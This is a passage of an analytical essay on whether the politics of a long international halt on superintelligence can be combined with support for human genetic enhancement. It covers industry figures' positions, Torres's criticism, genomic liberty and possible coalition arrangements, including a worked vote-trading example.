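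This explains much of the division among transhumanists. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence soon would almost certainly kill everyone, so on their view a 40-year wait is worthwhile even if only people now alive count. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and hopes to see the end of ageing has a good reason to oppose the same wait, even if they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about every kind of enhancement. The calculation ignores future generations, and anyone who counts them will usually accept a longer wait. Bostrom's own conclusion falls between these positions. *Transhumanism and AI* places him among those who want a slowdown or halt, but in the working paper he often favours moving quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

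Opponents of a pause also worry that prohibition would concentrate power. In a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen compared campaigners against AI to the Baptists who sincerely supported the prohibition of alcohol, and self-interested executives to the bootleggers who profited from it. He feared that regulation would protect a few approved companies from competition. The plan might concentrate power even more, because Scher and colleagues would end the halt with a single, globally monitored development project, and the plan's advocates would want exceptionally intelligent people to lead it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a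 well-designed institution, though nobody has designed that institution. But a company that controlled the first superintelligence would have at least as much power and probably less supervision, so this objection doesn't clearly favour continuing AI development.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that rivals won't stop. It claims that investors and armed forces want the technology too much for a petition to matter, and cites the failed 2023 pause letter as evidence. It adds that a Western ban would move research to China, North Korea, Iran or criminal groups, and concludes that a good superintelligence is the only defence against a bad one.

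This is a strong objection to a halt by Western countries alone. It is weaker against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would bind China and make a forbidden training run hard to hide. The proposed defence also assumes that somebody knows how to build a good superintelligence, which MIRI denies. But the author also believes that humanity has a cosmic duty to give birth to superintelligent "mind children", and no treaty could address that reason for opposing a ban.

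For supporters of enhancement, the most tempting argument against a halt is that advanced AI is the fastest route to better biology. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. If he is right, a halt would delay the technology that the plan needs. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* proposed reversing the plan by making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement. But this assumes that people have already solved AI safety, which is the problem they wanted enhanced researchers to solve.

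Yudkowsky and Soares accept a limited version of the argument. They think AI carefully targeted at biotechnology might speed up work on enhancement, and they want to stop only the race to superintelligence. Separating the two by computing power alone could be difficult. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, just above the draft treaty's limit, so similar models would need an exemption.

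### Who pays for both technologies

Some people finance both AI and reproductive genetics. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has invested in Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos, and in Conception, which is trying to make human eggs from stem cells. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that he and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, were also backing Preventive. That company had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, has invested in both OpenAI and the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics. Elon Musk owns an AI company and co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

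Armstrong, Thiel and Musk differ in what they say about restraining AI. In 2023 Armstrong wrote that "AI should not be regulated" and that the country needed to advance as quickly as possible. Thiel went further in private lectures in 2025. According to the Washington Post, he said that a modern Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky as an example. The two men had shared an enthusiasm for the future, and Thiel had been an early donor to the organisation that became MIRI, but they ended up on opposite sides. Musk has often warned about AI, but he presents Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with it. On that view enhancement is an alternative to a halt, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would lose a race with AI and could help only if the race stopped.

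Kian Sadeghi and Noor Siddiqui, the founders of the embryo-testing companies Nucleus Genomics and Orchid, don't appear to have taken public positions on halting AI. They have little commercial reason to, since their customers need fertility clinics and don't need superintelligence. Their silence doesn't support P3, but it doesn't help the plan either.

The Transhumanist Party's published positions don't support P3 either. Zoltan Istvan, the party's founder, ran for president in 2016 and wanted the government to classify ageing as a disease. But he also wanted stronger policies against existential risks, among which he listed AI, plagues, asteroids and nuclear war. According to *Transhumanist Party*, the American party also supports rights for AI systems that are "lucid", meaning aware of their own awareness. Preventing such systems from existing wouldn't violate those rights, because there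 would be nobody to wrong, but a halt might violate them if inspectors shut down a system that was already lucid. The party doesn't appear to have a position on pauses, and in any case it has never won a significant share of the vote.

Even Andreessen is weaker evidence for P3 than he seems. He writes that he believes in "Augmented Intelligence" as much as in artificial intelligence, but he describes this as intelligent machines assisting intelligent people, which would include a programmer using a chatbot. He doesn't mention genes or embryos there, and his section on becoming "technological supermen" recommends technical education and practical skills. A person can accept all of that without supporting human enhancement in the sense that matters to the plan.

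Most of the organisations have said nothing about a halt, so counting them therefore shows no clear majority against one. But opponents of a halt have more money behind them. Some of the most important investors in reproductive genetics have fortunes or companies that would suffer from a halt. The AI industry also spends heavily on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI development. No known supporter of enhancement has spent comparable sums in favour of a halt.

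### Slowing AI without halting it

P3 looked stronger before July 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wanted the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means controlling how fast AI systems develop better AI systems. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* called the letter the most important in years and listed 1,224 signatures, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

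The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They would use that time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, all of which they could do during a pause of a few months. Advocates of the two-part plan want a halt that lasts decades, and they want governments to start it as soon as possible.

They also explained why they had signed the letter while still working to build more capable systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them stopped, but whatever the others do, each does better by continuing. An executive in that position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still keep building more capable systems until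 one exists. An executive who doesn't want such a rule can give the same explanation, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer wants one. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need with White House officials.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of development, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed on the need to pace development and Musk posted "Dario is right". The firm commitment in this exchange was to admit evaluators. Anthropic promised to do so without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could discover that a system was dangerous,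 but admitting them doesn't commit a company to slowing down by any particular amount.

Musk's history is a reason for caution about statements that aren't backed by commitments. He signed the 2023 pause letter (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*) and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. People who start developing AI after asking everyone to stop may believe that they would do it more safely, but they still add another competitor.

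*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* separates people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who don't want to race at all, which is a better test than whether they have expressed general concern. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, as did many people who wanted the race to end. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence divided the two camps because signing it meant asking for a prohibition. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Thiel and Armstrong were not among its prominent signatories.

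P3 is now doubtful if a halt means any restraint on AI, because Altman and Musk invest in enhancement and have endorsed slower AI development. It remains plausible if a halt means the long prohibition that the plan needs. The letter is weak evidence about P3, since working at an AI company doesn't make someone an organised supporter of human enhancement. If 1,200 engineers want AI to slow down, that helps the case for restraint but doesn't show what they think about enhancing embryos.

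### People who back both halves

The clearest exceptions to P3 are a few writers and researchers. Benson-Tilsen calls a pause the top priority, but adds in *New cause area* that "in the long run, you still need an out!" Yudkowsky and Soares also put a pause first and enhancement second. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, invites investors, biologists and policymakers to help with enhancement. It also suggests that enhanced people who failed to solve alignment might still reduce the danger by designing better treaties, professional rules and government policies. This makes the plan less dependent on a technical breakthrough, but intelligence doesn't guarantee good institutional design.

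Another reader of Benson-Tilsen's proposal suggested a much cheaper way to raise intelligence. The reader estimated that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. No church or progressive group would object to protecting children from lead. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the idea but pointed out that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated. He wants many more people of exceptional ability, and removing lead mostly restores abilities that children would have had without exposure to it.

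The psychologist Geoffrey Miller supports both a halt and some enhancement, but wants less enhancement than the others. A reader of his published talk to the National Conservatism Conference asked whether he really opposed transhumanism. Miller replied that he had no objection to various reproductive technologies, including polygenic screening. He wrote that modest genetic change that made people a little healthier or smarter each generation was "fine with me", but replacing humanity with superintelligence was not. He thought transhumanism became dangerous when it turned into contempt for people as they are.

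Miller's kind of enhancement probably wouldn't be enough for the plan. Choosing among ten embryos might add about five IQ points. If every generation repeated that gain, a family would need 21 generations, or 525 years at 25 years each, to gain the 105 points (seven standard deviations) that Benson-Tilsen hopes for. Even if a halt held the yearly chance of AGI to 1%, the chance of reaching that goal before AGI arrived would be 0.99⁵²⁵, or about one in 200. Miller shows that a person can consistently oppose superintelligence and accept enhancement, but he isn't yet an example of someone who backs the whole plan.

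### Why the two positions are consistent

A principle that would justify Miller's combination is that improving humans keeps humans in charge, whereas superintelligence removes them. On this principle, the size of the increase in intelligence isn't the only thing that matters. People still govern when a cleverer generation takes over from its parents, but if a machine outperforms everyone at everything, they may govern only as long as it lets them.

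Yudkowsky and Soares also say humans come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest people share the basic social motives of everyone else. Someone a step or two beyond Einstein would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions, so other people could understand and judge them. An AI system might talk like a person without having anything like a person's motives. Another of Benson-Tilsen's readers argued that enhanced humans would certainly be conscious. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy whatever the machines achieved.

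Gradual enhancement tests the principle. Parents in one country might use safe embryo editing to make each generation 15 IQ points cleverer, slightly longer-lived and slightly less prone to jealousy. No child would differ from its parents more than some children do now, and every generation could stop. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the average person would be 20 standard deviations more intelligent than people today, live for centuries and feel too little jealousy to understand *Othello*. Nobody would have conquered or deceived anyone, but the people in charge would be very unlike present humans.

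If humans stay in charge whenever each generation freely hands over to the next, the outcome of enhancement is acceptable. But a similar transfer to machines might be acceptable too. People could give AI systems responsibility for one more decision each year, always because the systems have done well so far, until people make no important decisions themselves. This transfer would also be gradual and voluntary, so a defender of enhancement who rejects it needs some other way to distinguish the two cases.

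Family connection might make the difference for many people, since those alive at the end of the 500 years are descendants whose parents loved and raised them. It gives less comfort to families who refused enhancement. Their descendants would live among people far more capable than themselves, and could be left out of power even though humans were still in charge. If resemblance to present humans is what matters instead, the 500-year programme fails, and supporters should decide in advance how far enhancement may go.

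A better version of the principle is that people should be able to notice and correct a mistake. Enhanced children grow up and can tell others whether their parents chose well, so each generation can change course before the next. This supports taking small steps and listening to the people who have already taken them. It does not justify a sudden jump, whether to superintelligence or to children unlike anyone who has ever lived. Critics have told Yudkowsky that anyone frightened of superhuman machines should also be frightened of people with an IQ above 300 who still have ordinary human ambitions. Seven standard deviations above average is an IQ of 205, so the critics exaggerate the plan. But they are right that evidence about today's brightest people becomes less useful as the enhancement becomes larger.

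The principle of keeping humans in charge also fits Miller better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who eventually want aligned superintelligence. They want to preserve the influence of human values on whatever comes next, and that influence might survive even if humans no longer made the important decisions.

### Torres's criticism

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks this final aim discredits the whole plan. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that concern about AI and enthusiasm for enhancement belong to one ideology that seeks to replace humanity. Torres calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. According to Torres, its followers hope that a posthuman species will succeed ours, spread through space and live as digital minds.

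The argument depends on the difference between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction. If uncontrolled superintelligence would kill humanity and controlled superintelligence would help posthumans displace it, our species disappears either way. Torres calls the controlled scenario "digital eugenics" because it would replace people with supposedly superior beings instead of improving the species.

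Torres quotes Yudkowsky to support this. In a discussion with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, Yudkowsky said he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." In a separate interview, he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He has also questioned whether people should have ordinary children once they could have transhuman ones, and compared an unenhanced child to a "very crippled" one.

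These remarks are good evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't value the human species for its own sake, and a bioconservative could reasonably refuse to trust him with its future. They are weaker evidence that he doesn't care what happens to people. He said the sacrifice is not a choice anyone faces, and he saw a case for letting living people have eternal youth and refuse brain upgrades. Torres applies the same criticism to Soares but quotes nothing comparable from him.

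Torres also says that the two men conceal their wish to build superintelligence. They have been selective about where they mention this aim. A reader of the book might miss it, because the book emphasises that humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. But MIRI published the aim in the 2024 report that Torres quotes, and the book's website openly recommends human enhancement.

The claim that enhancement and superintelligence form one project is true for some transhumanists. The Mindplex article, for example, supports both mind children and the end of restraint. The claim isn't true for Miller, or for a couple who choose an embryo with a low risk of dementia. The couple's child will belong to the same species as everyone else. People with the same philosophical roots can also disagree about the decisions that matter most now, as Thiel and Yudkowsky do.

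Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Torres doesn't think it is close, but thinks it would probably annihilate everyone if it were uncontrolled, and that nobody could keep control of a system that constantly changes itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. If Torres and Yampolskiy are right, cleverer researchers couldn't solve alignment because it has no solution. At best they might prove that it was impossible, which would strengthen the case for never lifting the ban.

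This makes Torres a secular example of the conflict that P2 predicts. Torres and MIRI both want governments to stop the race, but Torres regards MIRI's reason for ending the halt as a threat comparable to the one the halt is meant to prevent.

### Genomic liberty

Benson-Tilsen answers the charge of eugenics with a principle he calls genomic liberty, which holds that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes without state interference. He compares it to freedom of speech. A person can think a choice immoral and still believe the government shouldn't forbid it. Eugenic governments decided which people should have children. Under genomic liberty, the decisions would belong to parents, who could choose traits that other people disliked, as when deaf parents choose to have a deaf child.

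The principle includes several more specific rights. The strongest lets parents refuse to intervene at all, so people who find genetic engineering abhorrent never have to use it. Benson-Tilsen thus gives ordinary children much firmer protection than Yudkowsky's remarks might suggest. Another right lets parents move a child towards the average. A couple whose children would otherwise have an expected IQ of 85 could raise it to 95, which would reduce inequality and is hard to describe as creating an elite. Parents may also choose genes they hope will help a child contribute to science. Families could therefore join the plan voluntarily, but the principle does not protect a government that produces children for its own purposes.

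In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen also wants a safeguard he calls a "motivational firewall", so that his hope of saving humanity never becomes a reason to pressure parents. This addresses state coercion better than it addresses Habermas's worry about children who know what others hoped they would do.

A critic in the same discussion objected that Benson-Tilsen won't control how societies use the technology. The critic suggested that if Bulgarians raised their children's intelligence and Romanians banned the practice, Bulgarians might come to treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, and that the technology should be cheap, widely available and first developed in a diverse liberal democracy. Wide availability would help with a division between rich and poor, but not with this one, because the Romanians in the example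 chose to ban the technology.

One exception to genomic liberty creates a problem for the plan. Governments could still ban choices that would clearly be very unsafe, including traits far outside the range of human variation. Benson-Tilsen's example is a man ten feet tall, who would be very ill. But by his own estimate of its rarity, the level of intelligence he wants has probably never occurred among the roughly 117 billion people ever born. Parents could claim the protection of genomic liberty for the first few steps toward that level, but they would need good evidence of safety to claim it for the last ones. Nobody can collect that evidence until children born with the earlier enhancements have grown up.

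## Political arrangements that might accommodate both halves

P4, the premise that the plan needs one coalition to back both halves, is true only if no other political arrangement could deliver both a halt and enhancement. At least five might. They differ mainly in what they require of people who want the halt but dislike enhancement.

| Arrangement | What its members agree on | What opponents of enhancement have to accept | How it might fail |
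|---|---|---|---|
| Halt-only coalition | Prohibiting superintelligence, with no position on enhancement | Allies who favour enhancement | Members extend the ban to biotechnology |
| Separate coalitions | One group works for the halt and another works for enhancement | A rival campaign, which they can still fight | The public comes to see one campaign, or the two campaigns get in each other's way |
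| Halt first, enhancement later | Prohibiting superintelligence now and arguing about enhancement afterwards | An argument they might lose | Members block enhancement or refuse to lift the halt |
| Linked bargain | One package containing a halt and some enhancement | The enhancement in the package | Too many people refuse to trade |
| Narrower programme | Promoting only the least disputed kinds of enhancement | Those kinds and no others | The gains are too small for the plan |

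Some of these can coexist. A halt-only coalition doesn't stop other people from campaigning for enhancement, for example.

### A coalition for the halt alone

People often agree on what to do without agreeing why, which Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God created it, and another because it might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling whether God exists.

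Yudkowsky and Soares want an agreement of this kind. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on their book's website, they ask for the largest possible coalition against superintelligence, including people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare and the use of AI in schools. In *Aligned to whom?*, they say people can agree on a ban without agreeing whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. This is a bigger concession, because someone who thinks humanity should never build it doesn't need the enhancement half of the plan.

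Having a variety of reasons can also help the coalition survive news that weakens one of them. In a discussion of MIRI's strategy update, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, asked why MIRI relied so heavily on the argument that alignment is hard, and worried about what would happen if researchers appeared to make progress on it. A broader coalition would lose some members in that case, but people who had joined because of unemployment, war or human dignity would still have their reasons.

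After the National Conservatism Conference in 2025, people concerned about AI safety argued online about how much allies need to have in common. Some thought an ally only had to want to stop AGI, for whatever reason, and compared an alliance with conservatives to America's alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. Critics replied that an ally's reasons affect how long the alliance will last. They suspected that some conservatives mainly disliked chatbots' liberal opinions, and that a company could therefore win them over with a conservative chatbot. One critic also expected these allies to oppose technologies that might protect people from AI, possibly including ways to raise human intelligence.

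The critics seem right that people's reasons for supporting a halt matter, and this is a problem for the plan. Someone who opposes superintelligence because they believe nothing should surpass humanity won't change sides if chatbots become friendlier, so they are a reliable ally for the halt. But they will probably be just as reliable in opposing the enhancement of children to seven standard deviations above average.

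The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed a theory of advocacy coalitions in the 1980s that helps explain when such differences matter. He distinguished deep core beliefs, about subjects like human nature, from policy core beliefs, which are basic positions in one area of policy. People rarely give up either kind, but they compromise more easily on details such as a computing threshold. Sabatier expected coalitions to hold together for a decade or more if their members shared policy core beliefs.

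Members of a halt coalition agree that nobody should build superintelligence now, but their deep core beliefs differ greatly. These differences may do little harm as long as the members deal only with AI. AI and reproductive medicine have different regulators, legislative committees and experts, so two people can be allies in one area and opponents in the other. The differences become harder to ignore when somebody connects the two areas, as the plan's advocates do when they say that humanity needs enhanced people to make AI safe.

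Opponents of biotechnology might also connect the AI halt to human enhancement. If the halt succeeded, they could use its experienced organisation and list of sympathetic legislators, and copy its law restricting research. Activists built alliances against genetic engineering and cloning without these advantages. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* suggested that a durable shutdown almost requires AI research to become taboo. If campaigners persuaded the public to shun scientists who take risks with humanity's future, people might also shun scientists who edit embryos.

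A coalition could reduce this danger by stating in its founding document that it takes no position on biotechnology. The statement would stop members from using the coalition's money and name against enhancement. Members could still campaign for or against enhancement under their own names.

### Campaign groups that take no position

PauseAI, a volunteer movement with national branches, already works much like a halt-only coalition. It wants governments to stop people from developing the most capable general-purpose AI until they know how to continue "safely and under democratic control". It describes its approach as "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", so volunteers may worry about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy as long as they all want a pause. It also asks them not to let their other political views distract them.

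PauseAI doesn't appear to have taken a position on human enhancement. Its members may be less hostile to it than churches are, since PauseAI's *FAQ* describes most of them as techno-optimists who were excited about the future before they became worried about AI. The condition about democratic control could still be an obstacle to the plan, because even if a small group of enhanced researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, PauseAI would also want ordinary citizens to have power over the result.

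ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies in Britain and the United States, doesn't appear to have a position on enhancement either. Its *About Us* page describes its work as reducing AI's risks to humanity and says the group has written draft bills for both countries. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. People can accept this argument whatever they think about enhancement. The essay appeared in Persuasion, which also carries a column by Francis Fukuyama, so its readers probably include some who share his fear of biotechnology.

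This silence on enhancement helps both halves of the plan for now, because neither group is trying to block enhancement and neither has given churches a reason to stay away. But both groups may have to take a position quickly if legislators propose to ban embryo selection in the same bill as superintelligence.

Agreement about the goal doesn't guarantee that a group will stay together. PauseAI's international organisation publicly broke with PauseAI US, although both wanted a pause. According to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the international organisation objected to attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Some commenters defended harsh moral criticism of people who build dangerous AI. Others thought it would drive away researchers inside the companies who could supply evidence for a pause. A coalition whose members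 also disagreed about whether to alter children could split over that too.

### Separate coalitions for the two halves

Two groups can support the same law without ever meeting. The economist Bruce Yandle described an example in 1983. Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Andreessen used the comparison to attack AI regulation, but it also suggests how each half of the plan could find backers who don't care about the other half.

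Fertility companies have a commercial reason to defend embryo selection, and parents who fear passing on a disease can make the moral case for it. Neither group needs an opinion about superintelligence. The part of the enhancement coalition that cares about AI is much smaller. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen complained that searches for human intelligence amplification turned up only a handful of results on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

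The halt could attract self-interested support too. If governments banned larger training runs but let companies keep selling existing models, the companies with the best models would no longer have to fear a rival training a better one. Those companies might lobby for a halt on these terms. They would also want to influence the details, for example by getting the computing limit set just high enough to allow their own next model.

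Some people support enhancement because they expect AI development to continue. *Transhumanism and AI* cites Laurent Alexandre, a French advocate of enhancing people so they can compete with machines for jobs. A halt would make enhancement much less urgent for him. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, where they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to race the Model T. They also favour enhancement, but not as a substitute for a halt. A campaign for enhancement might still recruit people who oppose a halt, and then have to choose between keeping them and supporting the halt.

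The research could also interfere with the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if scientists partly worked out how brains store thoughts and experiences, AI researchers might exploit the discovery before biologists could finish a useful implant. An enhancement coalition that won more money for this research could therefore make superintelligence easier to build. Genetic methods seem much less likely to have this effect, but they attract more political opposition.

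Journalists have already connected the two causes. In *Unnatural Selection*, Abby Vesoulis describes fears of uncontrollable AI alongside investors' support for companies that want to optimise embryos. Separate offices and mailing lists won't persuade the public that the two campaigns are unrelated if the same well-known people speak for both.

### A bargain that links the halt to enhancement

Legislators often support something they dislike in return for something they want more. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that an ordinary vote counts a mild preference the same as a strong one, whereas trading votes lets people give up what matters less to them. The US Congress has put farm subsidies and food aid for poor people in the same bill since 1973, so that rural and urban members each have a reason to vote for it. The House rejected the combined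 bill in 2013 and passed the halves separately, but Congress reunited them in the law it enacted the next year.

An invented example shows how trading could get a halt passed. A legislature has 100 members and needs 67 votes, as the Senate does for a treaty. Forty religious or precautionary members value the halt at +3, 40 technologists value it at −2, and 20 others value it at +1. Members vote for any proposal that makes them better off and against any that makes them worse off. The halt alone gets 60 votes and fails.

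Its supporters could add unrestricted enhancement, which the same three groups value at −4, +3 and −1, or only unregulated embryo selection, which they value at −2, +2.5 and −0.5.

| Group | Votes | Halt alone | Halt with unrestricted enhancement | Halt with unregulated embryo selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and precautionary members | 40 | +3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Technologists | 40 | −2 | −2 + 3 = +1 | −2 + 2.5 = +0.5 |
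| Others | 20 | +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Result | 100 | 60 votes, fails | 40 to 60 votes, fails | 100 votes, passes |

A package that allowed unrestricted enhancement would fail even if all 20 indifferent members voted for it. If embryo selection were the only enhancement allowed, every group would be better off than with no law.

In general, suppose that opponents of enhancement gain *g* from the halt and lose *c* from enhancement, while technologists lose *l* from the halt and gain *b* from enhancement. The package benefits both groups if and only if *c* < *g* and *b* > *l*. Here *g* is 3 and *l* is 2, so both groups benefit if opponents lose less than 3 from enhancement and technologists gain more than 2. Together the two groups have 80 votes, enough to pass the package without the others.

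The numbers overstate the bargain's appeal in at least one way. American parents can already choose embryos by predicted intelligence, so opponents of enhancement would be offering only a promise not to ban the practice. If technologists thought there was a 10% chance of a ban, a perfectly reliable promise would be worth 10% of 2.5, or 0.25, to them. The promise would make up for the halt only if they thought a ban was more than 80% likely. To offer technologists something new, opponents would have to give up a restriction they already have, such as the rider on germline editing, which they would probably find much harder to accept.

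On the other hand, the halt is only seven votes short. Its supporters don't need to satisfy all 40 technologists if a few care a lot about reproductive freedom and not much about AI. This is another reason P3 matters less than it seems to. Even if most organised supporters of enhancement oppose the halt, a bargain might win over enough of the rest.

But those seven technologists might instead ask for a weaker halt, with a higher computing limit or an exemption for medical AI, and other members might find this easier to grant than anything involving embryos. In its communications strategy, MIRI worries that legislators will turn laws meant to keep humanity alive into "ineffective compromises". The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off, even though each trade benefits the people who make it. One exemption might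 do little harm, but ten for ten groups of legislators could leave no effective halt. Concessions on enhancement at least don't directly raise the limit on AI.

### When a bargain does harm or cannot exist

If the same legislature needed only 51 votes, the halt would pass alone with 60, so its supporters would have no reason to link it to anything else. Adding embryo selection would reduce the religious members' gain from 3 to 1 without adding any votes the halt needed. Adding unrestricted enhancement would turn 40 sure supporters into opponents, so the package would pass only if at least 11 of the indifferent members voted for it.

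Linking the halt to enhancement might still help the halt survive. Technologists who lost the vote would want to repeal the law, but they might tolerate it if it also gave them something they wanted. Their tolerance would be useful over several decades, but supporters of the halt could offer the concession later, if repeal became a serious threat.

The arithmetic also works only if enough members are willing to compromise. Someone who believes that discarding an embryo kills a person may refuse to accept it in exchange for anything, including a lower risk of extinction. In the example, if all 40 religious and precautionary members took that view, the package could get at most 60 votes and would fail. It can survive up to 33 refusals, so at least seven of the 40 must support it, even if everyone else does.

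Catholic teaching leaves a little room for compromise. In the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II wrote that a legislator who could not overturn a law permitting abortion could support a proposal to limit the law's harm, as long as their own opposition to abortion was well known. By analogy, a Catholic might vote for a package that left embryo selection legal but limited how many embryos clinics could create. A package that protected selection without new limits would be much harder to defend this way. But limits strict enough to satisfy the bishops might make selection almost useless to parents.

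A bargain that everyone accepts can still fail later. Congress renews the farm bill about every five years, so rural and urban members can each punish the other for breaking the deal. A halt on the same schedule would give AI companies a regular chance to end it. A permanent halt would avoid that danger, but opponents of enhancement could keep the halt and return to campaigning against embryo selection. Legislators could write the law so that repealing one half also repealed the other, but anyone who wanted to end the halt would then have a reason to attack the enhancement half, which might be easier to repeal.

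### A halt first and enhancement later

MIRI's strategy update already puts the halt first and enhancement later. Nobody needs to settle the dispute about enhancement before signing an agreement to halt AI. But the coalition may have to last for decades to reach the enhancement stage.

Some political organisers would consider that unrealistic. One quoted in Commons Library's *How do you build a coalition despite frictions* says a broad coalition can't be kept together for long without a paying sponsor. The Future of Life Institute is now filling that role, but nobody can count on one nonprofit to keep providing money and attention until the 2050s.

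*The Coalition*, by MIRI's governance team, compares an international halt to military alliances that rivals formed against a common threat, sometimes while fighting each other. The alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union barely outlasted Germany's defeat, but NATO has lasted more than 75 years, even though two members, Greece and Turkey, have come close to war with each other. For its first four decades, however, NATO's members could see Soviet forces in Europe. If a halt worked, people would see no superintelligence, and many might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

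A coalition that fell apart after winning the halt might be less able to fight enhancement, but it would also no longer be there to defend the halt. Most of the legal obstacles to enhancement would remain, because opponents wouldn't need much organisation to defend the existing bans on germline editing.

If enhanced people grew up and said they had solved alignment, the coalition would have to decide whether to believe them. The Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting its proposed ban, but Yudkowsky said in the exchange about MIRI's strategy that present-day civilisation can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. Wei Dai replied that, if so, policymakers also can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right.

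The same difficulty returns when it is time to lift the halt. Enhanced researchers might recognise a real solution, but most legislators and voters would still have ordinary intelligence and might not. The researchers could earn some trust by doing work that others can check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify or medicines that succeed in trials. A good record there would be weaker evidence of their judgement about superintelligence, where a mistake might be impossible to correct. A computer could verify a proof about an AI without showing that the theorem covered everything people needed the AI to do.

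Refusing to lift the halt would also carry a risk. In the answers to *Chapter 13* on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that monitoring can't last forever and that humanity will eventually need some other way out. If the yearly chance of AGI were 1%, as supposed earlier, refusing for another 30 years would mean a 26% chance that somebody built it anyway. Assuming an unauthorised AGI would certainly be fatal, cautious citizens should prefer to wait those 30 years if they thought the enhanced researchers were more than 26% likely to be fatally wrong. They could reasonably think so and still respect the researchers' intelligence.

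Negotiators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing at the start on who would judge a proposed solution and what tests it would have to pass. But people who want a permanent ban would then see that they were signing a temporary one. Leaving the procedure vague would bring more of them into the coalition but make the later dispute worse.

### A narrower enhancement programme

Supporters of enhancement could limit themselves to methods that fewer groups oppose, such as embryo screening for disease, treatments for dementia, and cheap public health measures like removing lead paint. In the Harvard survey, screening for health conditions was far more popular than screening for other traits. Catholic bishops would still object to embryo screening, but would have no reason to object to the other two.

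If every couple chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten, and this raised the average IQ by even five points, the share of people above 160 would almost quadruple, from about one in 32,000 to one in 8,000. This assumes that IQ is normally distributed and that its spread stays the same. Such an increase might really help alignment research. But IVF accounts for only about one in 40 American births. If just those children gained five points, the number of people above 160 would rise by only about 7%.

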